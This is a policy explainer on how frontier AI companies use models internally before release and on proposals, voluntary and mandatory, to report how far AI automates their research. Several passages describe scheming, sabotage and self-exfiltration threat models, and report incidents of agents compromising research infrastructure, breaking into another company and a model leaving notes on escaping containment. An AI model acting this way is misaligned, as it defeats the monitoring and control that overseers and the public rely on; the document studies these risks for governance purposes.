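# Reporting internal AI use and automated AI research as an early warning for governments

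## How AI companies use their models before release, and what outsiders are told

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff typically use a new model for weeks or months before customers can, often to do research on the next model. Governments and the public usually hear about the model only when the company announces it. Several research groups, advocacy organisations and developers now propose that companies also report how much of their research AI is doing. They hope these reports would give early warning of a rapid gain in what AI systems can do.

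Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without releasing it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when engineers are still building a tool and nobody yet relies on it. Staff may use a different model from the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no outside user has, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and starting training runs.

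AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines it broadly enough to include any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, even a researcher asking a chatbot to fix a script. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, and those build the next. No company claims to have achieved this.

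### One research cycle

Researchers improve models by repeating a short cycle many times. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She writes code to test the idea, trains a small model on the new mix, reads the results, and decides whether to try the idea at a larger scale, change it or drop it. The fullest accounts of what AI does at each step are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Both companies are describing their own products from their own records.

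AI does the least at the start of research, when someone comes up with the idea. OpenAI sorted the text that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) produce for researchers into categories of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That measure probably understates AI's role, since a plan may fill a page and its code thousands of lines, but OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities. Agents can produce ideas within a problem that someone else has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which agents running on Claude, its family of models, studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The demonstration measured how much of the gap they could close between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct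 answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

AI has changed the code-writing stage most. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. An automated Claude reviewer now also checks each proposed change for bugs before it is merged.

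Someone then has to run the experiment, which means launching the training job, watching it, repairing it when it crashes and trying to make it cheap enough to repeat. Anthropic tests each new model on part of this work by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because Anthropic sets the goal and the test in advance, the exercise measures how well a model carries out an experiment and gives little evidence of whether it would know which experiment to run.

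Analysis means working out what a result shows and, often, why something broke. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days. This is a single case that the company selected, and Anthropic says its people are still better than Claude at knowing which results to trust.

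The last step in the research cycle is choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better proposal. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, the figures do not show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general. The rise over five months is more informative, though it also depends on Claude as the judge. At OpenAI, people decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully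 there needed at least one human intervention.

How much this speeds up AI research overall is disputed. OpenAI expects tasks that resist automation to become the bottleneck, with computing power as a further limit, so it warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Anthropic puts more weight on how much of AI research is incremental work, and argues that even if people still choose the direction, each of them now oversees far more of that work. Both companies use their newest model to help develop the next one, and they can do this well before the newest model is released.

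### What outsiders learn, and when

Release-based reporting is disclosure triggered by a model's public release. It usually takes the form of a system card, a technical document that the developer publishes at launch, describing the model's capabilities and safety test results. Claude Mythos Preview, the model from the speed exercise above, shows what this kind of reporting can miss.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff began to use an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, also puts internal use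 at six weeks or more before the announcement. In March, Anthropic was already polling its research staff on how much more they produced with the model. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reports that it came to use the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models.

In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the research automation threshold in its safety policy, which is set at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outside readers would have wanted to know about that doubt in February or March, but the company's most recent Risk Report,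 a regular publication on the safety of its models, had covered nothing more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Before releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave it to external testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Such tests show what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks, but not how heavily the company's researchers rely on it, which changes from week to week. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the British AI governance institute GovAI, makes the same criticism of outside evaluation in general. It argues that evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern them internally.

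Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, and on that trend six weeks is around a third of a doubling. The gap between internal use and release has also been much longer. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that Safe Superintelligence, which plans only one product, will very likely keep every earlier system to itself. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have systems far more advanced than the ones they offer the public. According to TRT Haber's Turkish account of the story, *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, people in the companies and in the research community have raised the option of keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only. Reports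 made at release would not cover those models.

Not all developers report safety results at release, either. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and could match a published safety result to 31 of them. Only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish system cards for some major launches. Outsiders can still learn about a released model in other ways. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by independent researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, none of which exists for a model that only employees can use.

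### Where the concern came from

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Safety policies at the leading companies then centred on testing models before public deployment, as had METR's own earlier work. The paper traces that approach to ordinary products such as cars, where crash tests make sense because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's servers. A test just before release would come too late to prevent theft, secret misuse by employees, or agents with unintended goals sabotaging research or copying themselves out of the company's control.

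METR thought such tests were probably necessary and did not want to abolish them. It asked companies to test models earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast the abilities of coming models, to monitor internal use, and to publish how they make decisions on these matters. It also asked for stronger whistleblower protections. It acknowledged that secrecy about a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft, an argument that opponents of disclosure still make.

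Three months later Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, turned this into a long report on how to govern internal deployment. They concentrate on two dangers. One is loss of control over AI systems that do AI research. They worry about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming system that writes the code for its successors could weaken the monitoring around it, gather computing resources and pass its aims on. The faster research went, the less time people would have to notice.

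Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a rough calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. If automated research raised the yearly factor to nine, a year's progress would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. On their exponential curve, progress would run twice as fast, although they describe this as a tripling of the rate. Tripling the rate would require a yearly factor of 27 and would fit a year's progress into four months. They assume the acceleration for illustration and do not claim that anyone has observed it.

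The other danger is that power becomes concentrated in very few hands, even if the AI does exactly what its operators want. A company, or a handful of people inside it, could gain abilities in persuasion, intelligence analysis and cyber operations that rival those of a state. Stix and colleagues describe a coup as the extreme case. The case for early warning rests on their further point that if the acceleration came from better software alone, the company would not need to make conspicuous purchases of chips or build new data centres, so there might be no "externally visible warning shots".

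Much of this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged a large gap in what outsiders knew about internal deployment. Researchers had by then seen only clumsy scheming, in controlled experiments. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but CSET called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warranted preparation now. By October 2026 the concern had reached civil-liberties lawyers. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, called for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models inside companies as well as on public releases.

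### Risks, incidents and the degree of automation

A company can report several things about its internal use of AI, including risks and incidents. Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why the model is safe to deploy. Rules in California, New York and the EU already require something similar. An incident report would cover events such as the one at OpenAI, which temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models on July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A government that received a report of this incident would learn what went wrong, but nothing about the research that agents were doing without problems.

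Proposals for early warning depend on reports about the degree of automation, meaning how much of the research AI does and how much faster the work goes as a result. Automation can increase for a year without an accident or any one model that would stand out in a risk report, and a company with little automation can still have a dangerous model. Maheshwari and colleagues do cite the pace of automation as one reason for regular risk reports. But OpenAI calls transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies.

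There are four positions on whether and how developers should report automated AI research. Some people want a law requiring developers to report it confidentially to the government. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make firms disclose AI's role in developing new models. Others rely on voluntary public disclosure, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun, although OpenAI also says that companies should have to track their progress publicly. A third group would use the risk reports that current law requires, and sceptics see no need for a separate duty. The four groups disagree about whether automation rises before capabilities do, whether anyone can measure it, whether outsiders can check a confidential report, and whether a government could act on what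 it read.

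## The case for mandatory confidential reports on automated AI research

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that the government needs regular, comparable figures on how much AI research AI is doing, and that companies will not provide them unless the law requires it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the fullest version of this case in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI regulation released on August 10, 2026, after cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In ARI's press release, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, by Rocco, the group's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which already work under clear federal rules.

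ARI wants the government to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, which explain how developers test models for dangerous abilities and what they do if they find any. Government examiners would check that developers meet those standards. Developers would also send the government confidential reports on the automation of their research, so that officials would notice if the standards or the checks fell behind the technology.

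DiMolfetta covered the reporting duty on October 26, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) followed a day later. The August plan already contains the duty, and it is unclear whether the two articles describe that plan or a newer, more detailed text from ARI.

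### Why ARI singles out AI research

ARI proposes that every safety framework cover five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control. Only automated research would have its own reporting requirement, and ARI gives three reasons.

One reason to require these reports is that automated research could speed up the other dangers. If AI systems do more of the work of building better models, the next model arrives sooner, and it may also be better at hacking or biology. ARI is especially concerned that the government could fall behind. Regulators would update the standards on a fixed cycle and examiners would test companies against them, which works only if AI improves slowly enough. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold between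 yearly reviews. If automated research halved the doubling time, it would grow 64-fold.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They worry most about fields where attackers can use a new ability before anyone can build a defence. Software companies can use a new model to find and fix their own weak points before hackers get access to the model. Preparing for an engineered virus this way is much harder, so faster progress in biology would leave less time for defences that are already slow to build.

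ARI also argues that people oversee AI research less as AI does more of it. A company can tell a regulator how its AI systems behave only if someone at the company is watching them. ARI therefore wants the reporting system in place early, because it will become both more necessary and harder to set up. Anthropic's staff often gave Claude Mythos Preview wider permissions, which fits this decline in oversight. Fist and colleagues give a more alarming example from security tests at OpenAI, where a model reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment measures. They caution that it is unclear where these notes were left and what they contained.

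These examples make the concern plausible, but they don't show that oversight always falls as automation rises. A company could hire more reviewers, or let agents do more routine work while people keep checking the risky steps. ARI cites no measurements on this point, but its proposal would produce some by requiring developers to report how much of the AI's work people check.

The remaining reason is that outsiders struggle to tell whether automating AI research would cause a runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls, for instance because computing power runs short. AI researchers themselves disagree about this. ARI argues that companies hold the evidence that would settle the question and have an incentive to keep it private, so disclosure must be mandatory and the same for every developer. Fist and colleagues found that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher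 trend of improvement, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speed-up in its figures as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues also describe a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter rests on the claim that companies are close to fully automating their research, but it gives no specific evidence.

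This is the strongest of ARI's reasons, because it holds even if the acceleration doesn't happen. If companies reported more and more automation while their models kept improving at the old pace, the filings would be evidence against the runaway theory. The weakness is that the filings would be confidential, so officials would get most of the evidence and outside researchers would get only the summaries that the government and the companies publish.

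People can accept ARI's reasons and still want a different remedy. Fist and colleagues ask companies to publish information on automation trends. They would legislate for incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how companies manage the risks.

### Who would file, and what they would report

The duty would apply only to developers that have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. ARI expects this to cover only a handful of companies.

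Only the largest training runs reach 10^26 operations today, but this threshold will become a worse guide to what a model can do as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Stix and colleagues used, a company could match one of today's 10^26 models a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and stay under the threshold. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would help write that definition. ARI also counts internal use as deployment, so a model that never reaches customers would face the same rules as one on sale.

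Each company would report every quarter on four categories of research activity, one of which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI keeps the categories broad so that they still apply if companies change how they build AI. Congress would write the categories into law and leave the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines to the regulator.

The main figure in each category would be a compute share, the fraction of computing power used for work that AI systems do autonomously. Suppose a company uses 10 million chip-hours to evaluate its models in one quarter, including 3 million for work that agents plan and run without a person directing them. The company would report a share of 30%. If the share rose to 60% the next quarter, the regulator would see the change even if the company had released nothing. ARI prefers this figure because an examiner can check it against records,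 although how well it captures automation is open to dispute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) also proposes that companies report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland's categories separate AI research, safety research and service to customers, and he wants the figures mainly as a first step towards slowing AI development.

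Companies could add their own estimates, such as researcher-equivalent hours, the time human researchers would have needed for the work AI did. Anthropic's estimate of how long its debugging job would have taken people is one example. An examiner cannot easily check such an estimate because nobody did the job without AI, so ARI would accept it only as a supplement.

Each report would also have to show whether people still meaningfully oversee the automated work. ARI's test asks:

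- whether people can and do step in before an AI system's output goes into other research;
- whether the amount and speed of the output leave a supervisor time to assess each automated action properly;
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- whether the review rules keep people in real control of decisions the AI would otherwise make alone.

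Alongside the test, companies would report how much of the autonomous output a person has examined. A supervisor approving 400 code changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so a company could truthfully report that a person looked at everything and still fail the test. Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer would not raise the reported figure, since ARI counts only checks by people.

If a company discovered a material shift in its automation between quarterly reports, it would have four business days to file a material-change report. That report would describe the gain using the same kind of auditable measures as the quarterly reports and list any steps in the company's safety framework that the change had triggered.

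Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much earlier the government might hear. Anthropic staff used the model for six weeks before its system card came out on April 7. If Anthropic had discovered a material jump in automation on March 10, two weeks after staff started using the model, its report would have been due on March 16, about three weeks before the card. A quarterly report for January to March could not have been finished until the end of March and might well have arrived after the card. Most of the early warning would therefore come from the material-change reports, but ARI puts no number on a "material" shift. If the threshold is high, the government would mostly learn of changes after the quarter ended, while a low threshold could bring a report with every new model.

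The filings would stay confidential, except for public summaries of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers this category the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to the public. The government would publish a yearly report that combines the companies' information. Developers would have to keep internal records, and if a filing raised questions, the regulator could examine the company or hire an accredited private examiner to do so.

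A developer that knowingly made false statements or failed to keep the required records would face penalties. One that found and corrected its own mistake in good faith would not, and ARI promises that no company would ever face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". These protections are meant to remove a reason to hide bad news. The government could still consider examiners' findings when judging whether a company has followed its own safety framework, and the findings could lead to stricter reporting. A company that truthfully reported crossing one of its own thresholds could face consequences for having done nothing about it, though not for the report itself.

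### The model in securities law

ARI borrows this design from the reports that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A company files a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year, with its accounts and management's explanation of them. If something important happens between these reports, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of its chief executive, it files a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The regular reports let investors follow trends, and the event reports prevent a company from withholding important news until the next quarter.

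The penalties work similarly. A company breaks securities law by knowingly hiding a loss, not by reporting one. If reporting a loss were also penalized, the companies with the worst news would have the most to gain from hiding it.

However, SEC filings are public. Investors and financial journalists read them, and shareholders can sue if a filing misled them. Under ARI's plan, officials and the examiners they appoint would have to catch most errors themselves. Companies also prepare their accounts under detailed rules that took decades to develop, and courts have long treated a fact as material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Nobody has written equivalent rules for automated research. The SEC's experience is therefore better evidence for the plan's timing and penalties than for officials' ability to interpret the numbers.

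### The bills in Congress

Two House bills introduced in 2026 would give the government some of this information. The broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, described it as a targeted bill with uniform standards instead of different rules in each state.

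The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as ARI, but its main duties apply only at a higher level of spending. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the previous three years. A company that spent $100 million a year on training would meet ARI's condition but fall well short of the bill's, unless it had large other development costs. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, more capable models could fall below the thresholds, which is the problem ARI wants regular reviews to fix.

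The bill covers some internal use. Developers would have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and an outside auditor would check every year that they follow those frameworks. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But "deploy" in the bill means giving a third party access to a model, so a company that handed far more of its research to AI would not have deployed anything new. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These must involve help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster AI research would fall under this definition only if it contributed to one of those harms.

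Trahan has reportedly been working on a version closer to ARI's proposal. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Similarly, ARI would let federal compliance replace a state rule only where the federal rule protects people at least as well.

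So far only press accounts describe the rework, and a lot depends on how the new text defines recursive self-improvement. If companies had to report only once people were barely involved, most of the change would already have happened. ARI's quarterly figures would also show AI's share of the work growing from small to large, which is more useful as an early warning.

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to debate and amend it in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September the bill was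 still in committee, and Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote of the full House in December. By December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is narrower but does mention automated research. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25 and described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to a Reuters account carried by PYMNTS. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behaviour or abilities they discovered in their models. The department would decide which models the law covers and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI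 Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Moran's office says that companies could file a first report quickly and add details later.

One clause in Moran's bill covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. According to PRIA's *HR9477*, an automated summary from a policy-tracking service, the clause applies to cases with serious security implications. The word "unprompted" excludes most of what worries ARI. People at Anthropic and OpenAI ask agents to write code and run experiments, and a company could automate nearly all of its research this way without a model ever acting unprompted. The clause seems better suited to catching a model that starts improving AI systems on its own initiative. That would be alarming, but the government would learn little from it about how much research AI was already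 doing on request.

Moran's bill also went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no amendments in July. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and that Moran now co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting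 might attract that much support, but he does not say the same of regular reports on research automation.

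## The case for voluntary public disclosure

Some people who share ARI's worry about accelerating research would rather have companies publish the figures than file them with a regulator. In a report for the Institute for Progress released four days before ARI's plan, Fist and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily publish much of the same data.

### What companies would publish

Fist and colleagues sort the useful information into five categories:

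- measures of general AI ability and of the science behind it, such as how much a model improves when a company spends more computing power on a given training method;
- tests of the skills that AI research needs, from debugging code to choosing between hypotheses and setting a team's direction;
- facts about how far each company has automated its own research;
- each company's methods for managing the risks of that automation, and any incidents that result;
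- each company's behaviour specification, a document describing the values and rules it trains its models to follow.

Facts about each company's own automation come closest to an early warning. A company would publish how its research staff and its use of AI change over time, which tasks it gives to AI, and how often people review the work or step in. It would also report how far its internal models outperform its public ones, and how it divides its computing power among training, other research and serving customers. Fist and colleagues also ask what drives each company's progress, such as larger training runs, better algorithms or better data.

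This list builds partly on *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. CSET warned that new data might not settle their dispute over how far AI progress would accelerate, because each camp would read it through its own assumptions about how research works. They still agreed that the evidence was worth gathering, and CSET marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable or especially easy to collect. These are the ones that only companies can supply:

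| Sign inside the company | What it could show | CSET's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of research spending | Whether leaders trust AI enough to give computing power to experiments it designed | None |
| Hiring patterns | Whether the company expects AI to take over junior engineering | None |
| Size and difficulty of tasks given to AI | How much responsibility AI has taken on | Valuable |
| Kinds of task in AI research | Whether people keep finding new work that AI can't do | None |
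| Gap between internal and public models | How far the company's own tools are ahead | Easy |
| Measures of research progress | Whether training methods are improving faster than before | Valuable and easy |
| Researchers' impressions | Where people still have to step in | Valuable and easy |

The distribution of research spending, the closest item on the list to ARI's compute share, got no mark. This is only weak evidence against ARI's choice, because agents did far less of the work at the time of the workshop, and an official who has to audit a figure may value different things from a researcher who wants to understand a trend.

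Benchmarks, the standard tests that outsiders can run on a released model, can't replace these signs. CSET ranked the skills of AI research from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting strategy at the top. It knew of no benchmark for ideas or strategy, so clear data on those skills might not appear until shortly before AI could do everything. A realistic test would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Anthropic's later comparison of Claude's proposals with those of its researchers is an attempt at such a test, and it depended on records that only Anthropic had. Anthropic also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

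### Why public, and why without a law

Fist and colleagues expect outside experts to use public data to model and forecast automation, and expect their published results to help governments respond. A dispute in April 2026 shows how this can work. Anthropic had reported a roughly fourfold increase in productivity among staff using Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. If the fourfold figure means that everyone works four times as fast, a gain ten times larger would be a 40-fold speedup, which Redwood's author thinks would do far more than double the pace. The author guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough, and believes that a model by the AI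 Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the required speedup at around eightfold.

One estimate is that a real fourfold speedup would already have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its pace. So either the productivity figure was too high or Anthropic was underrating what it meant. Neither estimate is a measurement, but policymakers can see from the disagreement which number to ask about next. If Anthropic had reported the same figures confidentially, officials would have had to spot the problem themselves.

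Fist and colleagues also cite the field's past openness as a precedent. In 2020 OpenAI published the architecture, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how computing power, data and model design affect a model's abilities. They want employees to press their leaders to publish such details again, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to promote the practice.

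Companies might object that publication helps competitors, but Fist and colleagues consider this manageable. They think the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies could not match, and accept that some particularly sensitive information might go only to the US government.

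They write, "we do not recommend legal mandates to disclose this information", and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and behaviour specifications. They don't argue the point at length, but they set general criteria for policy in this area. A measure should impose little burden if the feared risks never materialise, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. A duty to report on ordinary research fits these criteria less easily than a duty to report accidents, because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

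CSET reports that some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. It cautions that a strict legal duty to disclose could put lawyers in charge of what companies share, so that officials learn less than they do from conversations. Such a duty could also lock today's indicators into law just as researchers find better ones. CSET mentions gentler methods, including informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships with CAISI.

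ARI partly answers both worries. It would let the regulator revise the detailed measurements, and it promises no penalty for a truthful disclosure, which gives lawyers less to fear. Nobody has tested whether that promise would keep informal conversations going. CSET did not take a side, since the participants were split on whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory and on what should be public. One of its options is a two-tier system in which the government gets detailed information and everyone else gets a general account.

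### Anthropic's call to its rivals

Anthropic made the case for voluntary public disclosure in September 2026, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that a world considering a slowdown needs more information than it has. The company therefore published how much of its AI research AI does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the research work under human supervision. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, the company wrote that everyone should try to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" and let society decide how to use the information.

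Anthropic also urged other developers to publish similar figures regularly, using a public method so that people could compare them over time and perhaps between companies. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could reproduce its index from its own data, with a third party to validate the result. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that relying on AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk.

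OpenAI had published its first report eleven days earlier. It said it wanted to "encourage a norm of public disclosure" and help the field move towards shared standards, and a member of its team asked other AI companies to do the same. OpenAI published a second report on November 18. As of early December 2026, these two companies appear to be the only ones publishing a series of such reports, and there is no sign of one from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

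OpenAI has not adopted Anthropic's index either. Both companies borrowed from Epoch AI, but Anthropic used its scale for rating how automated a piece of work is, while OpenAI used its list of the tasks that make up AI research. OpenAI's headline figures in November were success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A company's agents can complete most of their tasks even if it gives them very few, so these figures don't show which company has automated more.

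Even reports from the same company can be hard to compare. In September OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), it counted 5.7 for each researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, the September figure is about 2.2 on the November basis (3.1 × 5/7), so agent use grew more than a direct comparison of 3.1 and 5.7 would show. OpenAI also reported an elevenfold rise since May on the new basis, which would not have misled readers. If a regulator had set the unit in advance, readers would not have needed to convert the figures.

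### What happens when the figures are awkward

A company that publishes voluntarily can stop whenever it chooses. Fist and colleagues invoke the history of open publication, but that was also a voluntary norm, and it faded as models became more valuable. CSET adds that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Anthropic faced both pressures in November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

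Which figures a company would want to hide isn't obvious, though, because a high degree of automation may alarm regulators and please investors. So far the two companies have published some unflattering information. The Indian Express reports that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Infobae reports that OpenAI included the view of one of its researchers who had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in generating ideas for much longer. But a few months of candour cannot show how a company would behave if its figures threatened a product launch. A company that publishes data for a single week can also choose which week, although nothing suggests that Anthropic chose this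 one to look better.

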